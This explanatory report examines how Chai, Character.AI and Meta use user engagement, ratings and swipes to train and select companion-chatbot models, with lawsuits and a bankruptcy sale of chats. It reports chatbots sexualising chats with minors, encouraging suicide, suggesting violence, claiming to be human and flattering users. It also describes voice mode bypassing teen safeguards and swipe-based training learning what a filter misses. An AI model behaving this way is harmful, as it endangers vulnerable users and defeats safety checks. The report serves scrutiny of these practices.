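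He also said that a user might send 150 messages in a typical session of about 90 minutes. If all of those went to one character, the 2023 version of mean conversation length would have excluded the conversation as too long. Chai Research's *CHAI SECURES INVESTMENT*, a 2025 funding announcement, presents the rise in average session time from 60 to 90 minutes as progress and notes that the new average exceeds the figures for YouTube and Instagram. It also credits a blend of ten 24-billion-parameter models with over 60% more engagement than OpenAI's GPT-4o, without saying how the company measured this.

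The company has also moved from selecting replies to changing the models that write them. WFMJ's *CHAI AI the Research Lab Has Now Trained a Social LLM*, a June 2025 company press release, lists DPO and GRPO among Chai's methods and says they use people's preferences to raise Elo scores and day-30 retention. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of replies to the same message, and training makes replies with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

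In 2026 Chai Research announced a tenfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It reported "continuous improvement" as training continued, but did not say what had improved. If it meant the reward model's score, that score would also keep rising during reward overfitting, even though users would be no better off. In its own work on AI characters, Meta came to warn against optimizing user signals directly.

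Chai Research's *Applied Research* names monetization and engagement as the metrics that better AI improves. A July press release (PRUnderground, 2026) put revenue at more than $100 million a year and the team at about 15 people. The app was then going through Apple's App Store review, and Beauchamp called the new version the safest yet, with a new system for enforcing rules and more human oversight. He said one of its aims was to protect users' long-term well-being. The release gives no test results for the system and does not say whether well-being is now a factor in training the models.

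App Store's *CHAI* listing rates the app 18+, with frequent "mature or suggestive themes" and infrequent sexual content. Monthly subscriptions cost $13.99 or $29.99.

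## Character.AI: swipes, star ratings and what is known of their use in training

Character.AI has collected the same kinds of reactions as Chai, from more people, but has said much less about how it uses them. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in November 2021. According to Contrary Research, which profiles startups for investors, they had worked together at Google on LaMDA, a family of conversational models, and left because Google was reluctant to release it. They released a public beta of Character.AI in 2022. That December, Bello (2022), an employee, wrote on Twitter that Character.AI was generating more than a billion words a day and that users had created over 350,000 characters.

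### Swipes, stars and user-written characters

When a character replies, the user can swipe for another version, return to an earlier one, edit the text or rate the reply from one to four stars. Some users treat swiping as part of the play. When a Reddit user was nervous about proposing marriage to a character, another pointed out that they could delete the response or swipe for another if it went wrong.

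Users also write the characters. Each has a greeting, which is the first message of the chat, and can have a short description, a long description and a definition thousands of words long. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) covers 2.1 million English greetings. Only 33% of the characters in the sample had a long description and 4% had a definition, so the model often had little information about a character besides the greeting.

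A character's greeting can start a romance before the user has typed anything. Lee and Joseph found arranged marriages and toxic relationships among the recurring themes, and greetings often portrayed the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other people in the scene. Their sample was not random, since they started with creators featured on the home page and worked outward through the accounts those creators followed. Still, their findings show that a chat that turns romantic is weak evidence about how Character.AI trained its model, because the character's creator may have set up the romance.

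### From in-house models to open ones

Many people assumed in 2022 that Character.AI ran on OpenAI's models. Bello replied that the company had "trained/aligned our models from scratch". Aligning a model means training it to behave as its developers want, which can be done with or without users' reactions.

*Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) summarizes a company blog post about a family of these in-house models. Kaiju came in sizes of 13, 34 and 110 billion parameters. The company designed it to be cheap to run, partly by using multi-query attention, which reduces how much the system has to store about the earlier conversation. This can lower a model's scores on some general benchmarks, but the company thought the savings were worth it. In a talk summarized in ZenML's *Scaling a High-Traffic LLM Chat Application to 30,000 Messages Per Second* (2023), a Character.AI engineer said the company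 adopted its attention design after checking that it did not hurt engagement much. Users' behavior therefore influenced the model's design, apart from any use in training.

According to Ellis, every Kaiju model went through fine-tuning and "reinforcement learning based on user feedback" before release. This is the most direct evidence that users' reactions changed the weights of Character.AI's models. But it is a single phrase from a passage about safety and alignment in a second-hand summary, and "user feedback" could mean stars, swipes or reports of bad replies.

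In August 2024 Google bought a nonexclusive license to Character.AI's language-model technology and hired both founders, along with about 30 of the company's 185 employees. AI Engineer's *Character.ai* gives the price as $2.7 billion in cash. In a statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Character.AI said that many more pretrained models had become available, so it would make greater use of other developers' models and put more resources into post-training. Post-training is everything done to a model after its initial training on huge amounts of general text.

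Contrary Research reports that Character.AI moved to open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 after the Google deal, while AI Engineer dates the shift to 2025. The shift may have been gradual. In August 2025 the company released software it had developed while looking for better ways to fine-tune the open model DeepSeek V3 (*Character.AI Open Sources pipeling-sft*, 2025). By December it was presenting its own pretraining methods as early work (Kim, *Character.ai Unveils Efficient Techniques for Large-Scale Pretraining*, 2025).

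When Character.AI uses an open model, most of the model's general ability comes from another developer, and Character.AI mainly contributes post-training. *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025) summarizes a company post that lists fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning among the company's methods. According to the post, feedback from the app's community also helps the company evaluate and optimize new models quickly. The summary does not make clear whether the company also trained the models on that feedback.

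### The evidence for each signal

Character.AI has told people who write characters that star ratings help train a character, and that users' feedback slowly influences its replies. This could mean that ratings change the model's weights, or that they help a separate program choose among candidate replies, as votes did at Replika. In personal notes titled *Character.AI*, lin-guanguo (2026) reports an "official position" that ratings mainly affect the rated character and do not change the base model's weights. The notes give no source for this and attribute to Character.AI a training method that comes from another project, so they are weak evidence.

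Learning from each character's star ratings separately would also be difficult. The median character in Lee and Joseph's data had 373 interactions. If these are messages and users rated 1% of them, as Chai's users did, that character would have about four ratings. For most characters, a useful system would have to pool ratings from many other characters.

There is less evidence about swipes. Ellis and Pinkston summarize company posts that mention feedback from users or the community, which may or may not include swipes. *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, a post by binghe2727, describes how a chat service can fine-tune a model on the replies people keep after swiping, then use the same choices as a reward. The post shows that the method is practical but names no company, so it is not evidence that Character.AI used it.

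The evidence that the company trains on the text of chats is firmer. According to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?* (2026), the company does this by default and documents an opt-out only for users in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. DeleteMe, a privacy service, reports that Character.AI says it uses some of the data and takes steps to remove personal information first. Edited replies are part of the chat, so they may be included in training, though the company may not treat the edits as corrections.

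Swipes could also affect a model indirectly if it is trained on chats. If Character.AI saves only the version of each reply that the user continued from, a model trained on those chats would learn from users' choices even if nobody had labeled a swipe as good or bad. Whether this happens depends on how the company stores and filters chats, which it has not explained.

Character.AI's terms allow more training on user data than the company has said it does. ConductAtlas' *AI/ML Model Training Using User Data*, part of a site that tracks changes in companies' policies, lists behavioral data alongside chats and voice recordings as material that may go into training. The terms of service also give Character.AI a permanent license to users' chats and characters, according to ConductAtlas' *Perpetual Irrevocable Content License*. The privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 offers no universal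 way to opt out of training (Terms.Law, 2026). These documents show only that training on swipes would be allowed, since a company can reserve rights it never uses. In June 2026 Character.AI made its own explanation harder to find by removing the "About our Model Training" link from the footer of its Safety Center (ConductAtlas, 2026).

Two other documents show an interest in learning from users. a16z, the venture capital firm that led Character.AI's $150 million funding round in March 2023, argued for feeding engagement back into the model. *Research Engineer*, a job advertisement for the post-training team, asked applicants to "identify quality signals to understand our model's performance in the real world". a16z's argument doesn't show that Character.AI did this, and a researcher could use quality signals only to compare finished models, not to train them.

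### Choosing models by A/B test

Character.AI's use of engagement to choose between models is better documented. Statsig, which supplies its testing software, describes the process in a customer story, *How Character.ai scales AI entertainment with AI experimentation*. New text models first go through offline evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. Character.AI then tries the models on live users and judges them by measures such as engagement and safety. Sri Lacoul, a data scientist at Character.AI, calls these experiments "the tiebreaker for determining which models would best serve our users' needs."

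Statsig has an interest in making its software sound essential, but Lacoul is speaking on the record for Character.AI. On the same page, Statsig reports that Character.AI had run more than 500 experiments so far that year. Many of these had nothing to do with language models, since Character.AI tests nearly every change that users see. Statsig credits experiments on monetization with a 3.5-fold increase in revenue.

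According to Pinkston's summary of Character.AI's August 2025 announcement, time spent on the platform rose by 22% and the number of sessions by 13% in tests of the company's new open-source models. Retention among lightly engaged users rose by 14%, and users rated 60% more messages as positive. Character.AI then began releasing one of the models, PipSqueak, to millions of people.

If the first two figures cover the same users, most of the extra time came from more frequent visits, because the average session lengthened by only about 8% (1.22 / 1.13). The rise in positive ratings partly reflects heavier use, since people who spend more time in the app see more messages to rate. Relative to time spent, positive ratings rose by about 31% (1.60 / 1.22). These figures don't measure what training on feedback contributed. The new models had a different base from the company's earlier ones, and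 a better base model could have produced much of the gain by itself.

An A/B test also measures engagement much more precisely than rare harm. Suppose one user in 50,000 has a dangerous conversation. A test group of 100,000 would contain about two such users, and if a new model doubled the rate, the company would have to distinguish four cases from two. Every user, however, contributes data on time spent. Unless the company sets separate safety requirements, as it may do through red-teaming, it is likely to choose between models based on engagement.

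In 2026 Character.AI replaced several older models with a set called PipSqueak 2. Staff opened a feedback thread on Reddit, and 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* found about 1,000 comments there, almost all negative. The top commenter called the model far too dramatic, and one user told 404 Media that it was generic and tended to narrate action without joining in the dialogue. The company had also added advertisements, usage limits and new content restrictions, so some of the anger may not have been about the model's writing. Users can also spend a lot of time with a model that commenters hate.

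In May 2026 the company responded with an experimental model, PipSqueak 2 Yap, which had more dialogue and lighter narration. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the company planned to collect feedback and then move the best features into the main model. Written complaints appear to have influenced the experimental model, since both changes match what users had asked for. The company could have made these changes through new training or new instructions in the prompt.

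### The filter and what a swipe record would teach

Character.AI has a filter, nicknamed Bob, that blocks sexual replies among other things. Users complained for months that it was too aggressive, and the company announced changes in August 2025, according to TechIssuesToday. RoboRhythms' *Character AI’s August 2025 Update Adds PipSqueak, Filter Tweaks, and New Tools* reports that the filter became better at recognizing adventure roleplay and that the company adjusted its models to trigger it less often.

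Swiping weakens any filter of this kind, because each new version is another chance for it to miss something. If the filter misses one sexual reply in ten, a user whose swipes produce ten such replies has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of seeing at least one. The lower swipe limits that RoboRhythms reported in 2026 would reduce this chance for free users, whatever the company's reason for them.

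Character.AI has not published a test of what a model would learn from these swipes, so what follows is inference. A developer using DPO could treat the version a user kept as preferred and the others as rejected. If a user who wants a sexual scene swipes past a polite refusal and a reply about a walk in the garden, then continues from a suggestive reply that the filter missed, training on this choice would make that reply more likely. Because every reply that users keep has passed the filter, the model would gradually learn what the filter overlooks, such as euphemisms. One persistent user would also count heavily, since someone who looks at ten versions and keeps one supplies nine comparisons.

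Swipes on blocked replies could affect training differently, because the user swipes after the filter removes the text and may have wanted exactly what it removed. If the developer records these swipes as rejections, training makes explicit text less likely. Combined with the preference for suggestive replies over chaste ones, this would push the model toward writing that stays just inside the filter's limit. If the developer discards blocked replies, only the push toward suggestive writing remains, and discarding every comparison from sexual scenes would remove most of that too. The effect of training on swipes therefore depends on how the company cleans the data and whose swipes it keeps. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025), so earlier records include their swipes.

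### How far "trained on engagement" is justified

Chai published its labeling rules and test results. Meta has described building reward models from both human judgments and users' behavior, and using reinforcement learning to improve measures that include engagement. These accounts let outsiders trace how users' behavior affected what the models produced.

Public sources document that Character.AI used "user feedback" in reinforcement learning, but not how it turned that feedback into a reward. "Trained on engagement" is probably accurate, at least for Kaiju, if "engagement" means any reaction from users. The public evidence does not establish that the company trained its models to keep people chatting longer. A reward based on star ratings would favor replies that people approve of, and Chai's results show that different signals can favor different replies. The evidence does support the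 claim that Character.AI used engagement to decide which finished models to release.

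## Character.AI: lawsuits over minors, the end of open-ended teen chat and the bankruptcy

Several families have sued Character.AI over harm to their children. A lawsuit can reveal internal records that a company would never publish, including any that show it trained its models to prolong conversations. But Character.AI settled the best-known case before trial, so most of what is public about that case is one side's allegations.

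Megan Garcia brought that case in October 2024 against Character.AI, its two founders and Google, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), he began using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters named after people in Game of Thrones. Within about two months he had become withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. He lost sleep and spent his school snack money on a subscription. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with.

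Garcia alleges that several characters engaged in sexual roleplay with him even though he had mentioned his age. She also alleges that one character kept bringing up suicide after he had first mentioned it. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with that character. Garcia says the character encouraged him.

### The design choices Garcia blames

Garcia argues that Character.AI made its characters seem human so that people would stay longer and hand over more data. Three dots appear while a reply is on its way, as if someone were typing. The chat screen resembles an ordinary messaging app, and a voice feature adds human tone and inflection. Characters write "Uhm" and "Heh", and many insist that they are real people if a user asks. The notice that everything characters say is made up appears in small type. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also cited flattery,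 a detailed memory of the user and "encouraging long conversations".

The company must have built the dots, the voice feature and the screen layout. Garcia says it also programmed the hesitant speech and the claims to be human, but a language model can learn both from its training text, where speakers hesitate and are nearly always people. Users' reactions could then strengthen both behaviors, since someone absorbed in a scene may swipe past a reply in which the character admits to being software. The complaint contains no evidence about which of these happened.

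It does report about two hours of tests that bear on who introduces sexual content. In one, a tester posing as a 13-year-old wrote 80 words to a character the app had recommended, and the character wrote 4,135. Garcia says the tester's messages were like those a child might send a parent, and that the character made the scene sexual. The app's filter blocked eight replies during the tests with this account, but the conversation stayed sexual. A filter that removes single replies leaves the rest of the scene for the model to base its next attempt on.

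In another test, the tester created a character named Beth Dutton, after a woman in the television series Yellowstone, and specified that she would never kiss anyone. The character kissed the tester after a few exchanges. Garcia takes this as proof that the company, not the creator, controls what a character does. But according to the complaint, a recognizable name can also influence a character's replies, so the model may have been drawing on what it had learned about the television character. Garcia's side also chose which tests to present, and there are too few to show how often characters behave this way.

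### What the complaint alleges about training

Garcia offers several explanations for the sexual replies. One is that Character.AI trained its model on internet text full of sexual material, which would not require engagement signals. Another is that the company trained the model on users' sexual and abusive chats, including her son's. She alleges the part about her son's chats "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that she believed it was true but lacked direct proof.

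The complaint also cites a news report that Character.AI had described its approach as a "closed-loop strategy" in which it trained its own model, ran the chatbots on it, and fed the usage data back into training. This supports the other evidence that the company trained on users' chats. But "usage data" is as vague as the "user feedback" in the description of the Kaiju models, so the report does not show that the company rewarded replies for keeping people in the app.

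Garcia's argument about motive rests partly on the company's finances. She puts its operating costs at $30 million a month and its paying subscribers at about 139,000. At $9.99 each, they would bring in about $1.4 million a month, and the company would have had to charge each of them about $215 to break even. She concludes that the app's real value lay in the data it collected. But startups often lose money while they look for users, and a company can value data without training its models to prolong conversations.

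The factual part of the complaint cites no internal Character.AI document about training or choosing models by session length. Garcia expected to learn more from the company's records. For example, some of her son's chats were marked "edited", and she could not tell whether the original replies, which she believed Character.AI had, were more or less harmful than the visible ones. Records of these edits, which can also be used to train a model, would have shown what the model wrote and what he changed.

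### The 2025 ruling and the settlement

Character.AI and Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that there was no legal basis for accusing them of wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Their main arguments were that the app is not a product under product-liability law and that the First Amendment protects the characters' words as speech that users have a right to receive. In a statement quoted by Middle Tennessee State University, Character.AI said it cared deeply about users' safety and wanted to offer a space that was "engaging and safe".

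Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would support a legal claim. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) therefore did not decide whether the app caused the boy's death or whether the company trained on his chats. Conway held that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that a language model's output is speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google for allegedly supplying part of the technology and for aiding Character.AI. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

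Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Missing age checks count as such defects. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. Engagement training illustrates the difficulty. A reward model that favors replies likely to keep a user talking is part of the app's design but affects the user only through the words it selects.

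The ruling also allowed a claim in which Garcia alleged that the company had used her son's data to hold his attention and collect more data for its models. Conway was not prepared to say that access to the app was adequate compensation for his data. Goldman objects that virtually every business keeps customers' data and uses it to encourage repeat business, so this reasoning would undo most of privacy law. His objection is strongest for ordinary records such as purchases, and less convincing for a child's private conversations if the company used them to make the child more attached to the app. Garcia never had to prove that it did.

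The parties settled and the case ended in October 2026, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). No jury decided whether the design was defective or contributed to the death. The case also produced no public finding on how Character.AI used swipes, ratings or session length. Jones notes that it remains unknown whether the boy's chats are still in the company's data and whether its models learned from them.

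### Other families and the states

Two more families later took legal action. One family's son began using the app at 15. His parents said he isolated himself, lost weight and had panic attacks, and that he became violent toward them after a character suggested killing them over limits on his screen time. The parents of an 11-year-old girl said characters had exposed her to sexual conversations from about the age of nine. The families blamed addictive design as well as the content of the replies.

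In 2026, Character.AI settled multiple lawsuits over self-harm and suicide, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Companies may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so a settlement does not show that the allegations were true. It also usually means that the evidence is never tested in public.

States can also sue on behalf of the public. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Character.AI designed its characters to entice children in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". According to Jones, the state also alleges that the company used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, concealed this, and failed to get verifiable consent from parents of children under 13.

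Part of this is consistent with the company's own disclosures. Jones cites a Character.AI support page that says the company trains its models on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal information. The page does not establish that the company concealed anything or broke the law.

### Common Sense Media's tests

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Character.AI with advice from two psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (April 2025) rates the app's overall risk "unacceptable" and recommends that nobody under 18 use it.

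The testers created accounts modeled on teenagers and adults and talked to characters by text and voice. They tested for a list of possible harms, including sexual misconduct, violence, manipulation, verbal abuse, drug use and self-harm. The app often refused inappropriate requests from the teen accounts, and it generally answered obvious signs of self-harm with a suicide hotline or another suitable response. It did worse with less obvious signs. When a tester described hearing voices, not eating and other symptoms of mania, a character stopped expressing concern and spoke enthusiastically about a camping trip away from other people.

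The most serious fault was in voice mode. When some testers switched from text to speech, the protections on teen accounts seemed to disappear, and one character was willing to engage in sexual roleplay with a tester who had said they were 14. This suggests a gap in the safeguards around the model more than a change in what the model had learned. In a test unrelated to age, the text filter blocked instructions for making a weapon, but a character gave them in voice mode.

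The assessment is good evidence that these failures were possible in early 2025, and the testers say they could reproduce the harms easily. For sexual content and self-harm, it gives examples instead of failure rates, so it can't show how often an ordinary teenager would run into them. The testers were looking for failures, often with prompts designed to produce them. The assessment also bases its rating partly on allegations from the lawsuits, which it presents as documented cases.

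Common Sense Media also connects the characters' behavior to users' feedback. It calls upvotes and downvotes central to companion apps' business and, like Replika's makers, warns that such feedback can make a model too agreeable. The warning relies on general research into language models, not on evidence of how Character.AI used its ratings. The testers did find the characters very compliant. When asked for brutal honesty with swearing, nearly all the characters eagerly insulted the testers, so a model that has learned to give users what they ask for can be abusive as well as flattering.

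### The end of open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI added some protections for teenagers after the first lawsuits, and in November 2025 it stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes the company calling its steps "extraordinary" and in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. In 2026 it announced further measures for its remaining users, including mental health resources for those who express thoughts of self-harm, closer monitoring of conversations and a way to block other users.

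Ending the chats avoids a problem that better filters don't solve. A filter can catch a sexual or dangerous reply, but it has little to flag when a teenager spends five hours a night in conversations whose individual messages look harmless. The restriction removes those conversations, including any that helped the teenager.

The restriction only works if the company knows who is under 18. When Common Sense Media tested the app, Character.AI relied entirely on the age that users gave. A year after the restriction, 2.1 million American accounts still belonged to registered minors, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). This figure is weak evidence of whether the restriction worked, because it can include accounts that nobody has opened for a year and it leaves out every minor who claimed to be an adult.

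The restriction also stopped the company from learning from new swipes and ratings by registered minors in open-ended chats. The company kept their earlier conversations, which became part of a bankruptcy case a year later.

### The bankruptcy and the value of old chats

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale. Character.AI owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that the court had approved rules for an auction on November 4. Disney had already offered $20 million for some of the assets.

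On November 14 Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been registered the day before, as the opening bidder for the app itself. The company tried to keep its backer secret, but Harrison Dupré reports that the judge required it to name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The opening bid was $10 million in cash plus some of the company's liabilities. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, points out that the contract would transfer users' chats to the buyer without the users' further consent.

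The sale covered conversations from more than 21 million American accounts. Hong reports that it also included IP addresses, location-related data, and risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. The proposed contract did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections and did not limit how it could use or pass on the data.

Old chats are valuable to a chatbot company partly because users want to keep them. A person who has talked to one character for two years is more likely to stay after a sale if the new owner keeps the character's chat history. The new owner could also fine-tune models on the chats, or use the old swipes and star ratings for direct preference optimization (DPO) and to train reward models.

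Such records are hard to replace. Paid annotators can say which of two replies they prefer, but they cannot supply two years of evidence about which users came back. A company with the raw records can also change how it defines a good reply. If it has been rewarding continuations and then learns, as Chai did, that rerolls may be a better guide to retention, it can relabel the old conversations without waiting for new ones. It can then reuse the records to train whichever open model is best next year.

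A responsible owner could use even the risk scores to train a program to recognize people in danger. But the scores would also let a careless or malicious owner pick out the most vulnerable users.

### The states' objection and the December auction

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the proposed terms. They argued that Character.AI had promised not to sell users' data, and that state law barred it from selling sensitive chats or chats that users had written as minors. At a minimum, they wanted the court to exclude those chats from the sale.

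According to Jones, the states also asked the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data. Deleting a conversation from storage does not remove its influence from a model's weights, and people can sometimes recover personal information from a trained model. The states pointed to earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. One involved Kurbo, a program that had collected personal information from children under 13. Garcia had asked for a similar remedy in her lawsuit.

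This remedy would require knowing which chats each model was trained on. The states' filings indicate that Character.AI told its proposed buyer it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Those records might also show whether it had trained models on swipes and ratings, a question left unanswered in Garcia's case.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 with a bid that Character.AI values at over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International (2026). Disney won a permanent, nonexclusive license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Smirks and Pangs' bid works out to less than $2 per American account, and it also covers the brand,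 the apps and the models. How much the buyer would have paid for the chats alone is unknown.

Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says that chats will move with the platform so people can keep using them, and that the buyer is committed to maintaining its privacy standards. But a buyer that runs the app can also train on the chats, so the distinction between selling the platform and selling the data matters less for training than for privacy.

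The company also says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. This meets one of the states' main demands, though perhaps not completely. Someone who joined at 15 in 2023 is now 18, and the announcement does not cover conversations that current adults had as minors. The sale also includes the AI models, along with whatever they learned from minors' chats.

As of December 5, 2026, the court had not approved either sale, and the states were still objecting. The judge was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month.

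## Meta's AI characters: fifteen rounds of optimization for engagement

Meta has published a much fuller account of its character models than Character.AI has. Its paper *CharacterFlywheel* describes fifteen versions of the model behind AI Studio, where users create characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Meta tested versions 1 to 7 mostly in-house, opened the product to the public on July 29, 2024, and released versions 8 to 15 between August 2024 and March 2025, about one a month. The deployed models had 70 billion parameters and were based on Meta's Llama 3.1.

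Meta wanted to increase engagement but could not train on it directly. A metric such as the average number of days people chat describes a group of users over a week, and no formula links it to a model's weights. Meta therefore trained with reward models and tested the result on live users.

### One cycle of training

Each cycle starts with users' conversations with the current version. Meta filters them for safety and privacy, removes near-duplicates and balances the rest. At least 10% of the sample must be opening turns, because first impressions matter, and no character may supply more than 3%, however popular.

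Suppose a user tells a character, a retired sea captain, that she failed her driving test. If Meta selects this conversation, annotators see the captain's description, the chat so far and two possible replies, and choose the more engaging one. They may also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, or rewrite a poor reply. In other sessions, annotators chat with a character themselves and compare two replies at every turn, sometimes mildly challenging the character to see whether it stays in role. Meta screens the pairs for differences in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model does not learn to favor replies just for being longer or having more emojis.

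The main reward model, which also has 70 billion parameters, gives each reply a score *r*. If *x* is the conversation and the character's instructions, *y*₁ the reply the annotator chose and *y*₂ the one they rejected, training minimizes

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)).

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The σ term is the same probability that DialogRPT used for pairs of Reddit comments. Meta also trained a second model that takes both replies as input and picks the better one, but used it only for evaluation.

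Next, Meta builds a fine-tuning set. It applies best-of-N selection to each sampled conversation and keeps the winning reply as a training example if its score exceeds a threshold. Some candidates come from 405-billion-parameter models that Meta trained in parallel but did not deploy, so the smaller model also learns from larger models' replies. Meta fine-tunes Llama on the selected replies, safety examples and general data, then uses a small round of DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style.

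The last step is reinforcement learning, for which Meta first used a version of DPO. It later switched to GRPO, which Chai also lists, after an A/B test showed 1.52% more engagement breadth. During training, the model adds one reply to a fixed conversation and is rewarded only for that reply, so the captain is not directly rewarded for a reply whose benefit appears ten messages later.

The choice of conversations for this stage mattered more than the choice of method. Training on chats with the latest version instead of earlier ones raised engagement depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Meta also wanted to focus on conversations the model handled badly, and at first selected those with low average scores. But the reward model generally scored long conversations lower, so this rule picked roleplay and romantic chats four times too often. Meta switched to conversations where the scores of different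 replies varied widely.

Finally, Meta runs an A/B test for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one.

### What annotators and users each decide

The main reward came from paid annotators' preferences. Meta also trained smaller models to predict five user reactions: sending another message within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. In the end it used only the predictions of another message and a thumbs-up, and only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies for the fine-tuning set. Chai, by contrast, trained its main reward models on whether users continued the conversation.

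The paper is not entirely consistent about this. An early passage describes the reward as a combination of annotators' preferences and predicted user reactions, while a later one says predicted reactions are unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, citing the failure of version 12 as one reason. This hints that version 12 may have been trained more directly on user reactions, but the paper does not say so.

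Annotators also disagreed so much about which reply was more engaging that a single person's label could hide a real improvement in the reward model. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. Training raised the reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but accuracy stayed at about 59 or 60% when measured against the label of one annotator chosen at random.

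Preferences collected in one month were also a poor guide to the next month's. On later batches of comparisons from live annotator chats, reward models were right only 50 to 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Once Meta added a batch to the training data, accuracy on held-out comparisons from that batch rose to between 63 and 67%. Reward models become less accurate as the product, the characters and the competing replies change, which is a practical reason to repeat the whole cycle every month.

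Users still influenced the models in other ways. Their conversations determined which situations the models were trained on, and Meta used their behavior in A/B tests to judge whether a version had worked. Although annotators judged individual replies, Meta measured its progress by how much people used the product.

### How Meta measured engagement

Breadth measures how regularly people use the characters. Let *Y*(*i*, *d*) be 1 if user *i* engaged on day *d* and 0 otherwise. For *n* users over *D* days,

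Breadth = Σ *Y*(*i*, *d*) / (*n* × *D*), summed over all users and days.

Depth measures how much people do if they use the characters at all. Let *S*(*i*) be user *i*'s total engagement over the week, such as the number of messages sent. Then

Depth = Σ *S*(*i*) / (number of users with *S*(*i*) > 0).

Meta reports the lift, the percentage by which the new version's figure exceeds the old one's, but does not publish the underlying figures.

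Depth can be misleading on its own because it leaves out people who never chat. Suppose a test has four users. One chats on all seven days and sends 70 messages, another chats on two days and sends 10, and two never chat. Breadth is 9 / 28, or 32%, and depth is 80 / 2, or 40 messages. If the second user stopped chatting because of a new model, breadth would fall to 25%, but depth would rise to 70 messages even though total messages fell from 80 to 70. Conversely, a version that attracts many casual users can lower depth, so the two measures have to be read together.

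### Results of the eight launched versions

The last two columns below show win rates, or how often the reward model rated the new version's reply higher than the previous version's. Meta calculated one rate on conversations from the public product and the other on those from internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
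| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4 ± 1.3% | +3.5 ± 4.4% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (September) | +1.7 ± 1.0% | +1.4 ± 4.5% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1 ± 1.2% | +3.8 ± 3.5% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (October) | +4.5 ± 1.0% | +18.2 ± 2.5% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (November) | +0.05 ± 0.4% | −2.9 ± 2.7% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1 ± 0.6% | +19.4 ± 2.3% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (February) | +8.8 ± 2.4% | +11.2 ± 3.9% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
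| 15 (March) | +0.4 ± 0.5% | +5.0 ± 1.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta's headline result is that seven of the eight versions improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Seven versions improved on each measure, but six improved on both, because version 8 fell slightly in breadth and version 12 fell in depth. Only four (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) improved on both by more than the margin of error. The largest gains in breadth and depth came from different versions.

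These are still large effects for a mature process repeated monthly. If each version was tested against the one before and every gain lasted, the eight results would multiply to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth. Each test ran for a week, so nobody has shown that the gains lasted. Meta's chart shows overall engagement rising over the same months, but the paper says that model updates do not account for all of the growth.

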